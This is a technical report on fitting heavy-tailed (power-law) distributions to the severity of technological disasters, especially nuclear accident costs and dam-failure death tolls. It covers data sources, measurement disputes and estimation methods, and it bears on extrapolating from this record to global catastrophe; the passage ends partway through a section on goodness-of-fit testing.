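# Heavy-tailed severity distributions of technological disasters and their extrapolation to global catastrophe

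## What a heavy-tailed severity distribution is

In many records of technological disasters, such as reactor accidents, dam failures and chemical explosions, a handful of events account for most of the deaths or money lost. Statisticians describe such records with heavy-tailed distributions, which they use to estimate how often large disasters recur. Some researchers extend these distributions far past the largest event on record, to disasters that would kill a sizeable part of humanity.

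The costs of nuclear accidents illustrate the pattern. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, compiled 174 accidents at nuclear facilities since 1946 and put a dollar cost on each. The Fukushima disaster of 2011 makes up nearly 60% of the total, and including it multiplies the average cost of the other 173 accidents by about 2.5. Human heights vary much less. Newman, in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, gives about 180 cm as a typical adult height and 272 cm for the tallest man on record. Adding that man to a group of 173 men of typical height would raise the group's average by about half a centimetre.

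### Severity, frequency and the survival function

Severity is how much harm one event does, which analysts measure in deaths, money or, for reactor accidents, released radioactivity. Frequency is the number of events above a stated size per year, or per unit of exposure such as a reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year). The two need separate estimates because one can fall while the other rises. Wheatley and colleagues found that accidents per operating reactor became rarer from the 1970s on, but that the costs of accidents after about 1980 have a much heavier tail than those of earlier ones.

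The survival function gives the probability that an event, once it happens, has a severity of at least x. If 40 out of 200 recorded accidents killed 100 people or more, the survival function at 100 deaths is 0.2. The tail is the part of this function that covers the largest severities. A tail is heavy if it falls more slowly than any exponential curve, so very large events are rare, but their probability is not negligible.

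A tail is fitted only to events at or above a threshold severity, written u below, because small events often go unnoticed and few quantities follow one simple curve over their whole range. Wheatley and colleagues set u at 20 million dollars. The fitted tail also has an upper limit, the largest severity physically possible, above which it no longer applies.

### Exponential, lognormal and power-law tails

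The tail that matters most here is the power law, or Pareto distribution. Its survival function above the threshold is

P(X ≥ x) = (x/u)^−α

where α is the tail exponent. An exponential tail has the form e^(−λ(x−u)) instead, with λ setting how fast it falls. A lognormal distribution is one in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve.

Suppose the threshold is 10 deaths, and one in ten accidents above it kills at least 100 people. All three kinds of curve can match that figure (the lognormal here has its median at the threshold), but they give very different probabilities for deadlier accidents.

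| Deaths, at least | Exponential | Lognormal | Power law (α = 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10^11 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10^111 | about 1 in 1.2 million | 1 in 1,000 |

A record of a few dozen accidents would probably rule out the exponential, but it might well leave the other two hard to tell apart. Those two differ by a factor of more than a thousand at 10,000 deaths.

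Analysts usually plot such data with logarithmic scales on both axes, so the
distance from 10 to 100 deaths is the same as from 100 to 1,000. Taking logarithms of the power-law formula gives log P = −α log x + constant, which is a straight line of slope −α on these axes. An exponential tail shrinks by a fixed fraction with every added death, and each tenfold step along the axis adds ten times as many deaths as the one before, so its curve gets steeper and steeper. The logarithm of the lognormal's probability density is quadratic in log x, so the density plots as a downward-curving parabola.

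On log-log axes, a lognormal density is a parabola, and a wide one looks nearly straight over a short range, so a straight-looking plot is weak evidence for a power law. *Power-law size distributions in geoscience revisited* (2018) confirmed a plain power law for Californian earthquakes but found that a lognormal truncated at both ends better describes wildfires and karst sinkholes.

Newman proves that the power law is the only distribution that looks the same at every scale. The proof assumes that multiplying all sizes by any factor b changes the density p(x) only by a factor that doesn't depend on x, so that p(bx) = g(b)p(x). Differentiating with respect to b and then setting b = 1 gives x·dp/dx = constant × p, whose only solutions are powers of x. This makes extrapolation easy, perhaps too easy, because the exponent α alone fixes the relative frequency of events at every size above the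 threshold, and the shape of the curve doesn't show where extrapolation should stop.

### The 10^−α rule

Under the formula, an event ten times larger is 10^−α as likely, whatever the starting size. Wheatley and colleagues estimate α at about 0.55 for nuclear accident costs after 1980. With that exponent, 28% of the accidents above any given size are also above ten times that size. The share is 10% with α = 1 and 1% with α = 2. A lower exponent therefore means a heavier tail, and the differences grow with size. An event a thousand times larger is 2.2% as likely at α = 0.55, 0.1% as likely at α = 1, and one millionth as likely at α = 2.

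The exponent depends on the measure of harm as well as on the hazard. *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction* (Hanson, 2007) collects published exponents for many kinds of disaster. For hurricanes, the exponent is 0.98 for dollar losses but 0.58 for deaths. Raising the threshold tenfold therefore makes hurricanes that exceed it about ten times rarer when harm is measured in dollars, but only about four times rarer when it is measured in deaths. Hanson notes that exponents tend to be highest for energy, lower for money, and lowest for deaths. He suggests, but does not claim to show, that large shocks may do extra harm by disrupting the society they hit.

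The same rule shows which events account for most of the expected harm. Events that kill 1,000 to 10,000 people are 10^−α times as frequent as those that kill 100 to 1,000, and ten times as deadly, so they contribute 10^(1−α) times as much expected harm. At α = 2 this ratio is a tenth, so small disasters account for most of the harm. At α = 1 every tenfold range of deaths contributes equally. At α = 0.55 each range contributes 2.8 times as much as the one below it, so most of the expected harm comes from the largest events that are possible.

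### Infinite means on a finite planet

The mean severity is the sum of the contributions from these bands. If α is above 1, the contributions shrink from band to band and the mean is uα/(α−1). If α is 1 or less, they never shrink, so the mean is infinite. The variance, which measures spread around the mean, depends on the squares of the sizes. Squares grow a hundredfold per band, so the contributions to the variance change by a factor of 10^(2−α) per band, and the variance is infinite if α is 2 or less.

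*Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) gives the reciprocal of a random number between 0 and 1 as a simple example of an infinite-mean distribution. The reciprocal exceeds 10 one time in ten and 100 one time in a hundred, which is a power law with α = 1. The paper also lists published exponents below 1 for real losses, including about 0.85 for the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta and around 0.7 for some windstorm losses. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) cautions that nobody can be certain that a real dataset comes from an infinite-mean distribution, however well one fits.

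Any actual set of disasters has a finite average, but Newman explains that if the distribution's mean is infinite, this average is not a reliable guide to the next set. The largest of n events typically grows in proportion to n^(1/α). At α = 0.55, a record with ten times as many accidents typically has a largest accident about 66 times as costly, and the average rises more than sixfold instead of converging. According to Wheatley and colleagues, the largest event also accounts for roughly 1 − α of the total. That would be 45% here, compared with nearly 60% for Fukushima, though the comparison is loose because the 60% covers all accidents since 1946 and the exponent covers only the later ones above the threshold.

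This problem does not affect the median, which equals 2^(1/α) times the threshold, or about 71 million dollars with these values. The observed median after 1980 was 77 million dollars.

The true mean has to be finite, because no disaster can kill more people than are alive. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) addresses this problem for wars, whose death tolls seem at first to follow a distribution with an infinite mean. Over the range that history covers, a tail that ends at the world's population looks almost the same as one that never ends, and the two differ noticeably only near the limit. Cirillo and Taleb therefore transform the data so that the limit moves to infinity, fit the tail, and then transform back to compute the mean. The resulting mean is finite and at least 1.5 times the average in the historical record. *Tail Risk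 of Contagious Diseases* (2020) applies the same method to pandemics.

On a finite planet, an "infinite mean" is actually a finite mean that depends on the upper limit, which is usually unknown. For α below 1, the mean grows roughly in proportion to the limit raised to the power 1 − α. At α = 0.55, uncertainty of a factor of 1,000 in the limit produces uncertainty of a factor of about 22 in the mean. Chen and Wang still defend unbounded models. They argue that these models often fit better and that imposing a cap can produce varying or misleading results. This seems right for events of about the sizes on record, but it is much less convincing for events close to the limit, where the bounded and unbounded curves diverge.

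### Two exponents under one letter

Published papers use α for either the exponent of the survival function, as above, or the exponent of the density, which describes how likely events are in a narrow range around each size. The survival function at x is the integral of the density from x upwards, so its exponent is lower by one. Newman reports the density exponent, as does *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007), a standard guide to fitting these curves. Chen and Wang, Hanson, and Wheatley and colleagues report the survival exponent. Newman's boundary of 2 for an infinite mean is therefore equivalent to Chen and Wang's boundary of 1.

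Confusing the density exponent with the survival exponent can cause large errors. Newman lists a density exponent of 1.80 for the intensity of wars between 1816 and 1980, measured in battle deaths relative to population. The survival exponent is 0.80, so a war ten times as intense is 16% as likely. Someone who took 1.80 for the survival exponent would get 1.6%, and for a war a thousand times as intense, their estimate would be too low by a factor of a thousand. Estimates can still disagree after conversion; for example, Hanson cites 0.41 for war deaths, a far heavier tail than 0.80. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima and tails, often uses ξ = 1/α instead, and the mean is infinite when ξ is 1 or more. Below, α always means the survival exponent, and density exponents have been converted by subtracting one.

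### From a fitted tail to a global catastrophe

To extrapolate to disasters larger than any on record, an analyst estimates how often events above the threshold u occur and makes an assumption about how the tail continues beyond the data. If it continues as the same power law, the yearly frequency of events of size x or more is the frequency above the threshold times (x/u)^−α. For example, if one accident a year kills at least 100 people, accidents that kill at least 100,000 would happen about once in 45 years at α = 0.55, once in 1,000 years at α = 1, and once in a million years at α = 2. These return periods are the average times between events of at least that size if frequency and distribution stay constant. Hanson cautions that an exponent is known to hold only over the range of sizes in the data, and he treats its continuation as a reference case from which real hazards may depart in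 either direction.

The remaining step is to decide whether the new hazard belongs to the same class as the old ones. The frequency and the exponent both come from a set of past cases, called a reference class, and they apply to the new hazard only if it has similar causes and limits. There is no formula for deciding this, and for a technology that has had no large disasters, the whole estimate may well depend on it.

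In this report, a global catastrophe is an event that kills at least 10% of humanity, about 800 million people. There is no agreed definition, as *Extinction of the human species* notes, but a tenth is a common choice. A 2016 report by the Global Priorities Project, quoted in Gizmodo, refers to roughly a tenth of the world's population "or a comparable impact". The forecasting tournament described in the blog post *The Extinction Tournament* required more than 10% to die within five years. The time window matters because, by the post's figures, the Mongol conquests and the Black Death each killed about 20% of the people then alive, but over decades, so it is unclear whether any event in recorded history would count.

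Extinction means that nobody is left, although the tournament drew its line at fewer than 5,000 survivors. It is the upper limit on deaths, where a fitted power law stops being trustworthy. Extinction kills only ten times as many people as the smallest global catastrophe, so applying the 10^−α rule mechanically at α = 0.55 would imply that 28% of global catastrophes end in extinction. But whether the last few thousand people survive depends on things like bunkers and remote islands, which don't affect the death toll of a dam failure.

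## Compiling the record of disasters

Before fitting a tail, an analyst must decide which events belong in the record, what counts as one event, and how to measure the harm. These choices can change the tail considerably. Chernobyl's death toll, for example, is either ordinary for an industrial accident or among the highest on record, depending on which deaths the analyst includes.

### Which events qualify

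The most comprehensive open source is EM-DAT, the Emergency Events Database, which a research centre at the Université catholique de Louvain in Belgium has run since 1988. Under EM-DAT's *Entry Criteria*, a disaster qualifies if at least 10 people died or went missing, it affected at least 100 people, or it led to an emergency declaration or a call for international assistance. Delforge, Wathelet and colleagues report in *EM-DAT* that staff publish an entry only when they have at least two distinct sources. By the end of 2023 the database had records of more than 26,000 disasters since 1900. About 36% of them were technological, most often transport accidents.

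EM-DAT includes any event that meets at least one of its criteria, so it also contains events with few deaths. For example, it counts a 1996 food-poisoning outbreak in Sakai, Japan, as an industrial disaster, with 10,000 people injured and 8 dead. Its events with fewer than 10 deaths are only those that were large in some other way, so they are a poor sample of small accidents. A fit to EM-DAT's death tolls should therefore start at 10 deaths or higher.

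The Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland keeps a narrower record, the Energy-related Severe Accident Database (ENSAD), which covers accidents in the coal, oil, gas, hydropower and nuclear industries, from extraction to waste. Its threshold for inclusion is lower than EM-DAT's, so it includes a mine explosion that kills seven people, which EM-DAT might not. An accident qualifies if it involves at least 5 deaths, 10 injuries, 200 evacuees or 5 million dollars of losses, and there are further criteria for spills and contaminated land.

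Nuclear accidents rarely kill even five people immediately, so a threshold based on deaths would leave almost no events to fit a distribution to. Benjamin Sovacool, an energy policy researcher, used historical archives, newspapers, magazines and press wires to compile a list of 99 accidents between 1952 and 2009, including any that caused at least one death or more than $50,000 in property damage. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (Sornette, Maillart and Kröger, 2012) used this list.

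Wheatley and colleagues kept Sovacool's rule in their 2015 preprint and described their search in more detail. They searched for terms like "nuclear power" or "atomic energy" in the same sentence as words like "accident", "meltdown" or "leak". They drew on research papers, company filings, press releases and English-language newspapers. Accidents anywhere in the fuel cycle qualified, including those at uranium mines and during road transport.

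A search like this mostly finds accidents described in English. The preprint lists 31 accidents in North America over 4,212 reactor-years since 1980 and 12 in Western Europe over 4,813, so the North American rate is about three times as high. The US regulator publishes tens of thousands of event reports, which makes costly American accidents easier to find, though American plants may also have had more of them.

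Compilers also have to decide where one event ends and the next begins. EM-DAT records disasters country by country, so one that crosses a border becomes several smaller entries. The nuclear lists instead combine events with a common cause, so the three meltdowns at Fukushima count as one accident. Combining events tends to make the tail heavier than splitting them does. Combining seems right for nuclear accidents, because the usual fitting methods assume independent events, and one tsunami caused all three meltdowns.

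### From 99 nuclear accidents to 1,250 events

The nuclear record has grown a lot since Sovacool's list, but the number of accidents large enough to affect the tail has grown much less. The 2015 preprint had 174 accidents. *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2016) summarized an analysis of 216, but the number above the 20-million-dollar threshold rose only from 103 to 104. The other additions were, on balance, too small to affect the fitted tail. They also add little to the total cost, since the ten costliest accidents account for about 94% of it.

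In *Open Comprehensive Nuclear Events Database*, Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018) presented a new record of about 900 events, which they described as much higher in quality than Sovacool's. They consulted more than 1,000 documents, found official sources for over 90% of the events, and had an expert in nuclear technology review the entries. They also argued that accidents at weapons plants and experimental reactors don't belong in a count of core-damage accidents at commercial plants. The preprint mixes these categories, and eight of its 15 costliest accidents happened at Sellafield, Rocky Flats, Kyshtym or a test site in Idaho. But all eight date from before 1980, so they don't affect the exponent that the preprint estimates for later accidents.

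*The ETH Zurich Curated Nuclear Events Database* (Ayoub, Stankovski and colleagues, 2021) describes the database that this record grew into at ETH Zurich, a Swiss university. The database holds 1,250 events, about seven times as many as the preprint. The team chose events for their significance to safety, especially as possible precursors, meaning events that could have led to a serious accident if more had gone wrong, and many of them cost little and hurt nobody.

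The tsunami that led to the meltdowns at Fukushima Daiichi also flooded Fukushima Daini, a plant about 10 km to the south. One of Daini's external power lines survived, so operators could still monitor the reactors from the control room, and the staff prevented an accident at all four. The event hardly registers in a list of disasters, but it is one of the most informative precursors. Other precursors include a valve that stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1977, two years before the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and the partial flooding of the Blayais plant in France in 1999.

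Engineers use precursors to estimate how often core damage occurs. For each precursor, they calculate the probability that the core would have been damaged, given the plant's condition at the time. They then add up these probabilities and divide by the number of reactor-years. The resulting rate draws on hundreds of events, whereas only three commercial plants have ever had a full core-damage accident. Precursors also show where accidents start. According to *The ETH Zurich Curated Nuclear Events Database*, 52% of the events began outside the nuclear island, the part of the plant that contains the reactor.

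None of this helps much in estimating how costly an accident becomes once it happens, so the 2018 paper still relies on actual accidents for that estimate. Fitting a severity tail to all 1,250 events would mostly add near misses and make the sample look much more informative about large disasters than it is.

### Deaths and money

Deaths are the easiest harm to compare across industries, and records of them are usually the most complete. In EM-DAT, only about 20% of entries give any figure for economic damage, and insured losses are better recorded than uninsured ones. But death counts leave out most of the harm from an accident like Fukushima, where the main consequences were evacuation, contamination and the loss of power plants.

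The 2015 preprint therefore converts every loss into 2013 dollars. It adds up destroyed property, emergency response, clean-up, evacuation, lost production, fines and legal claims, plus 6 million dollars for each death, the lower bound of the values that US agencies use for a statistical life. At this value, four deaths put an accident over the 20-million-dollar threshold even if nothing was damaged.

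Which costs to include is a judgement call and can change the ranking of the largest accidents. The 2018 paper re-estimated the costs, this time including replacement electricity and safety upgrades at other plants.

| Accident | INES level | Magnitude | Cost in the 2015 preprint | Cost in the 2018 paper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fukushima, 2011 | 7 | 7.5 | $166 billion | $244–415 billion |
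| Chernobyl, 1986 | 7 | 8.0 | $32 billion | $213–356 billion |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | 5 | 7.9 | $2.8 billion | $110–225 billion |

The 2018 figures are in 2017 dollars, but inflation explains very little of the difference. In the preprint, Fukushima cost five times as much as Chernobyl, but the 2018 ranges overlap, so it isn't clear which accident cost more. Fukushima's share of the total also drops from nearly 60% to about a third.

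The cost of Three Mile Island changes the most. Its 2018 cost includes 100 to 200 billion dollars for safety upgrades around the world, and Wheatley and colleagues concede that this amount could be left out because the upgrades were beneficial. Without them, the accident cost roughly 10 to 25 billion dollars.

The 1975 fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama raises the same problem. A worker looking for air leaks with a candle set fire to a seal, and the fire disabled safety systems at two reactors, but neither core melted. The 2018 paper puts the cost at 32 to 54 billion dollars, of which 30 to 50 billion is the effect on the rest of the industry. The fire is therefore the fourth most expensive event in the database. It is not among the preprint's 15 costliest accidents, although the last of those cost only 1.3 billion.

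So the measured size of a nuclear accident depends heavily on whether the reaction to it counts as part of the harm. The reaction probably should count when measuring the burden on society, but it is less clear that a regulator's decision to upgrade dozens of other plants should count when predicting how a physical accident grows.

### INES and the magnitude scale

The official measure of nuclear accidents is the International Nuclear Event Scale (INES), which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced in 1990. It runs from level 1, an anomaly, to level 7, a major accident, with 0 for events below the scale. Levels 4 and above count as accidents. Each level is supposed to be roughly ten times as severe as the one before.

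The scale is awkward for fitting a tail, partly because many events have no public score. Scores could be found for only 72 of the preprint's 174 accidents, including 74% of those in Western Europe but just 20% of those in North America. The IAEA publishes recent ratings, such as one for a level 2 incident at the Cofrentes plant in Spain in May 2026, but according to the preprint it provides no historical database.

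The scale also combines different kinds of harm. A single radiation death can make an event a level 4 accident, while a near miss cannot score higher than 3, however close it came to an accident. According to the 2018 paper, a 10% chance of a level 7 accident ought to rate about 6, because a tenth of 10^7 is 10^6.

The worst problem for extrapolation is that the scale stops at 7. An accident a thousand times worse than Chernobyl would get the same score, so the scores carry no information about the far end of the tail.

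Wheatley and colleagues measured how far INES scores and costs diverge by fitting a straight line to the scored accidents:

log10(cost in millions of dollars) = 0.64 + 0.43 × INES level

On this line, costs rise by a factor of about 2.7 per level, well below ten. A level 7 accident should cost about 4.5 billion dollars, but Fukushima's cost in the preprint is 166 billion. Fukushima would need an INES level of 10.6 to fall on the line, and Chernobyl would need a level of about 9.

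The mismatch between INES levels and cost shows that someone who used the levels to estimate cost would badly underestimate the largest accidents. It doesn't show that the IAEA misjudged the radioactivity released at Fukushima, because INES has no financial definition, as noted in the preprint.

The Nuclear Accident Magnitude Scale, which David Smythe proposed in 2011, avoids the ceiling. The magnitude is

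M = log10(20R)

where R is the radioactivity released, in terabecquerels. One terabecquerel is a trillion radioactive decays per second, and the factor of 20 keeps the numbers close to INES levels for reference events. Each additional unit of M means ten times as much radioactivity, with no maximum. Fukushima's magnitude of 7.5 corresponds to about 1.6 million terabecquerels and Chernobyl's 8.0 to 5 million. If R follows a power law with exponent α, then M follows an exponential distribution in which each additional unit makes an accident 10^−α as likely.

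A continuous formula depends on accurate measurements, and the preprint has magnitudes for only 33 events. Three Mile Island's magnitude of 7.9 looks odd. It implies a release about two and a half times Fukushima's, for an accident that cost a sixtieth as much. Yet Sornette and colleagues described the release at Three Mile Island as small and left it out of their count of large releases. The two accounts seem hard to reconcile, and with so few values near the top, one wrong magnitude could matter.

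### Banqiao and Chernobyl

The Banqiao dam in Henan, China, collapsed during a typhoon in August 1975, along with dozens of smaller dams. According to official figures, about 26,000 people drowned. Including deaths from the famine and disease that followed brings the toll to about 171,000, and the highest estimates are around 230,000. The estimates differ mostly because some exclude these indirect deaths.

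Estimates of Banqiao's death toll range from 26,000 to 230,000. On a log-log plot of dam failures, replacing the lowest estimate with the highest moves Banqiao almost a factor of ten to the right but leaves its height unchanged, because it is still one event and still the largest. If the curve for the smaller failures passes through 26,000 at that height, a toll of 230,000 would make Banqiao look like an outlier that needs a special explanation, and the evidence for an additional mechanism would come from the choice of death toll.

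Banqiao could also drop out of the record if a compiler classified it as a flood, and therefore as a natural disaster, because the typhoon came first. No agreed standard determines how to classify such a case. EM-DAT's *Classification Glossary* describes its definitions of technological hazards as legacy ones that do not follow any international glossary.

The uncertainty is much larger for Chernobyl. About 30 workers and firefighters died within a few months. In 2005 the Chernobyl Forum, a group of UN agencies and the three most affected countries, projected up to 4,000 eventual deaths from radiation among the most exposed people. Projections for all of Europe are in the tens of thousands, and one widely criticized estimate is close to a million.

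The larger projections depend on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk is proportional to dose, even at very low doses. Multiplying a tiny risk by hundreds of millions of people gives a large number of deaths, though no one can identify the individual victims. If the true risk at very low doses is zero, most of these projected deaths will not occur.

In a record of immediate deaths, Chernobyl would rank near the bottom of EM-DAT's range, while the highest projection would put it above Banqiao. The disputed death toll also affects cost data, since at $6 million per death, 4,000 deaths add $24 billion and 16,000 add $96 billion. The preprint's total estimate for Chernobyl is $32 billion, which would cover at most about 5,300 deaths even if the accident did no other damage.

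Fukushima raises a similar question, since the 2016 summary counts at least 573 deaths from the evacuation. A record of the accident's effects on people should include these deaths, but it is unclear whether a record of radiation accidents should, because the deaths resulted from moving people away from the radiation.

These disputes have a fairly small effect on the fitted exponent. The usual estimate of 1/α is the average of ln(x/u) over the events above the threshold u, and a logarithm grows slowly. The preprint's sample after 1980 contains 59 accidents. In a sample of that size with an estimated exponent of 0.55, making the largest accident ten times as costly would lower the estimate only to about 0.54. The average cost would change far more, as would any comparison between the largest event and the fitted curve.

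### Accidents missing from the record

Small accidents are much more likely to go unrecorded than large ones. French nuclear operators report about 12,000 events a year and classify 600 to 800 of them as significant for safety, according to Wheatley and colleagues, but hardly any of these reach the INES database. The number of reported events is also a poor guide to safety, because a plant that reports more of them may just have a more honest operator. France's nuclear regulator, ASN, cautions in its annual report for 2024 that event counts are not in themselves a safety indicator.

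Whether this distorts the exponent depends on how reporting changes with size. If half of the accidents of every size are missing, the estimated frequency is half the true frequency, but the exponent is unaffected. If instead the probability that an accident is recorded grows in proportion to x^δ, the density of recorded accidents is proportional to x^(−α−1+δ). The record then appears to have an exponent of α − δ, and the tail looks heavier than it is.

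The bias can be substantial. If a tenfold increase in cost makes an accident 1.5 times as likely to enter the record, δ is about 0.18, and a true exponent of 0.73 would look like 0.55. Raising the threshold until nearly every accident above it is on record removes the problem but shrinks the sample. As expected, the preprint's estimate is stable for thresholds between 20 million and 1 billion dollars and falls for thresholds below 20 million. This is some reassurance, though it can't rule out accidents that a government concealed.

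Reporting has also improved over time. The number of disasters in EM-DAT climbs steeply from the 1960s on, and EM-DAT's *Specific Biases* attributes most of the increase to better communications and more systematic collection. It strongly recommends leaving out data from before 2000 when studying trends. Someone fitting a tail would then lose Banqiao, Chernobyl and the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India. But the older data are biased towards large disasters, because EM-DAT accepts looser criteria for past events without good numbers, such as "the worst disaster in a country or region". This makes the early tail look heavier.

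Other biases can make disasters look smaller than they were. When a source gives only an order of magnitude, such as "thousands affected", EM-DAT's staff enter the minimum, here 2,000. Half of the database's 20 main sources cover only natural hazards, so its records of technological disasters depend more on press agencies, which may stop updating a death toll once news coverage ends. EM-DAT's *General Issues* also refers to studies that found a weak correlation between EM-DAT's figures and those of other databases. A heavy tail is therefore much better supported if it appears in two independent records than if it appears in EM-DAT alone.

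### Slow harms

Some of the deadliest technologies never enter these records. EM-DAT's *General Definitions and Concepts* defines a disaster as an "unforeseen and often sudden event", and lists of accidents need a date and a place. Asbestos deaths have no single date or place, because the cancers usually appear decades after exposure, in people who worked at thousands of different sites. The World Health Organization attributes more than 200,000 deaths a year to asbestos, about as many as the highest estimates for Banqiao. Air pollution causes about 7 million deaths a year, according to the WHO figure that the 2015 preprint quotes.

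Slow harms would be hard to add to the list because it is unclear what counts as one event. Asbestos could be counted as one event with many millions of deaths, one event per country, or one per factory, and each choice would produce a different tail. Leaving slow harms out is defensible for a study of accidents, but a tail fitted to sudden accidents cannot be used to estimate the probability that a technology kills a tenth of humanity over fifty years.

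## Fitting the tail and testing the fit

Many studies fit a power law to the largest events using a procedure that Clauset and colleagues set out. The analyst chooses a threshold, estimates the exponent α from the events above it, tests whether a power law could plausibly have produced them, and then compares the power law with other distributions.

Each step can go wrong when the record is short, as most disaster records are. Ten invented losses, in millions of dollars, illustrate how: 20, 24, 30, 37, 48, 66, 100, 180, 500 and 6,000. The threshold is 20.

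### Choosing the threshold

Setting the threshold too high discards good data, but setting it too low includes events that don't follow the power law, which usually makes the tail look too heavy. Wheatley and Sornette (2015), in *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails*, explain that this happens because the survival function on log-log axes is typically flatter among small events and only becomes straight further out.

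Clauset's rule treats each observed size as a candidate threshold. For each candidate, the analyst fits a power law to the events above it and measures the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) distance, which is the largest vertical gap between the fitted and observed survival functions. The rule selects the candidate with the smallest distance. The gap grows when the threshold is too low, because the fitted curve has the wrong shape for the data, and when it is too high, because few events remain and random scatter increases.

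The rule is appealing largely because it requires no judgement from the analyst. However, when Clauset and colleagues tried it on artificial data, it needed about 1,000 events above the threshold to work well, whereas the nuclear record has 104.

Later work found errors in both directions. In *On a minimum distance procedure for threshold selection in tail analysis* (2018), Drees, Janßen and colleagues showed that the rule tends to set the threshold too high. When data follow a power law exactly, the best choice is to keep everything, but the rule discards more than a quarter of the data in about a quarter of large samples, and more than half in 8% of them. The variance of the estimated exponent is 88% larger as a result. The usual 95% confidence interval also misses the true value more than 8% of the time, because it treats the threshold as known.

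Corral and Deluca (2012), in *Fitting and goodness-of-fit test of non-truncated and truncated power-law distributions*, point to simulated data for which the rule sets the threshold far too low. The fit then includes events from outside the power-law range, and the goodness-of-fit test rejects a tail that does follow a power law. The direction of the error probably depends on the shape of the data below the true threshold. Corral and Deluca prefer the lowest threshold at which the power law passes the test comfortably, for example with a p-value above 0.20.

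*Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis* (Belzile and Davison, 2026) reviews more than 40 rules for choosing the threshold and tries many of them on summer rainfall in Padua. Several rules gave the lowest candidate threshold, about 14 mm, which left 663 days of rain to fit. Another gave 25 mm, with 271 days, and another gave 48 mm, with 54. Belzile and Davison suggest a minimum of about 20 events above the threshold. They advise against always keeping a fixed share of the data, such as the top tenth, because the share should shrink as the record grows.

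For a record of about a hundred disasters, it seems better to report α over a range of thresholds than to rely on any single rule for choosing one. But estimates at neighbouring thresholds use mostly the same events, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

### Estimating the exponent

For n events above the threshold u, the estimate is

α = n / Σ ln(x/u)

where the sum runs over all n events. If sizes follow a power law, ln(x/u) follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/α, so the formula is just one divided by the average logarithm. Statisticians call this the maximum likelihood estimate, meaning the value of α that makes the observed losses most probable. For death tolls, which are whole numbers, Clauset and colleagues replace u in the formula with u − ½, which is accurate to about 1% for thresholds of six deaths or more.

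The logarithms of the ten losses add up to 16.0, so α is 10/16.0, or about 0.62. The standard error is roughly α/√n, or 0.20. The largest loss contributes 5.7 of the 16.0. Without it, the estimate is 9/10.3, or about 0.87, and a loss a thousand times the threshold becomes less than a fifth as likely. The outlier tests described later address whether the largest loss belongs with the others.

Even with the 6,000 included, an exact 95% confidence interval for α runs from 0.30 to 1.07, so we can't tell from these losses whether the mean is infinite.

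The simple formulas are also slightly off for small samples. On average, the estimate is too high by a factor of n/(n − 1), or 11% for ten losses. Correcting for this lowers the estimate from 0.62 to 0.56, and the more exact formula for the standard error gives 0.25 instead of 0.20. Clauset and colleagues recommend caution with any sample of fewer than about 50 events.

The standard error measures only random sampling variation. *Power Laws Associated with Self-Organized Criticality* (2025) describes such errors as a lower limit on the uncertainty, because they leave out systematic problems such as a badly chosen fitting range. Its evidence includes 11 phenomena analysed by Newman and later by Clauset and colleagues. The two sets of exponents should match, but the two studies chose fitting ranges and applied maximum likelihood differently. For wars, Newman's exponent is 0.80, while Clauset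 and colleagues report 0.7, with a standard error of 0.2.

### Why a straight line misleads

An older method is to plot the observed survival function on log-log axes and fit a straight line by least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances from the points to the line. For the ten losses, this gives an exponent of only 0.41.

| Method | All ten losses | Without the 6,000 |
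| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum likelihood | 0.62 ± 0.20 | 0.87 ± 0.29 |
| Maximum likelihood, corrected for small samples | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| Least-squares line | 0.41 ± 0.02 | 0.69 ± 0.003 |

The errors in the last row, which standard regression software would report, are far too small. Removing one loss changes the slope by more than ten times the larger error.

The software gets the errors wrong because its regression formula treats the ten points as separate measurements, each with its own random error. The points are not independent, because they are cumulative counts. The point at 100 represents the four losses of 100 or more, and the point at 66 represents the same four plus one. The loss of 6,000 counts towards all ten points, so a single chance event of that size affects the whole plot.

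The line also gives too much influence to the least reliable point. The loss of 6,000 lies far to the right of the others, so it strongly affects the slope, although its height reflects a single event. The line doesn't describe a valid distribution either. At the threshold of 20 it gives a probability of 0.88, but the probability there must be 1 because every loss in the sample is at least 20.

The line through all ten points explains 97% of the variance, but lognormal data can also produce values that high.

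Clauset and colleagues tested these methods on 10,000 artificial values with a true exponent of 1.5. Straight lines fitted to two kinds of histogram gave exponents of 0.39 and 0.19. A line fitted to the cumulative counts gave 1.487, which is much closer, but its stated error was 0.0003, so the estimate was more than 40 standard errors from the true value. Maximum likelihood gave 1.50 with an error of 0.02. In *Problems with Fitting to the Power-Law Distribution*, Goldstein, Morris and Yen likewise found that straight-line fits are biased and that maximum likelihood is far more robust. The cumulative fit becomes less accurate if the tail has an upper limit, because the survival function then bends downwards near the limit.

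### Testing whether a power law is plausible

Maximum likelihood always produces an exponent, even for data that look nothing like a power law. As Corral and Deluca point out, the estimate depends on the data only through their geometric mean, which is about 99 for the ten losses. Ten losses of 99 each would also give an exponent of 0.62.

The analyst also needs a goodness-of-fit test. In the version by Clauset and colleagues, the analyst first measures the KS distance between the data and the fitted curve. The analyst then draws thousands of artificial datasets from the fitted power law, fits a new power law to each, and measures each dataset's distance from its own fit. The p-value is the share of artificial datasets with a larger distance than the real data. Clauset and colleagues reject the power law if p is 0.1 or less. They recommend about 2,500 artificial datasets for a p-value accurate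 to about 0.01.

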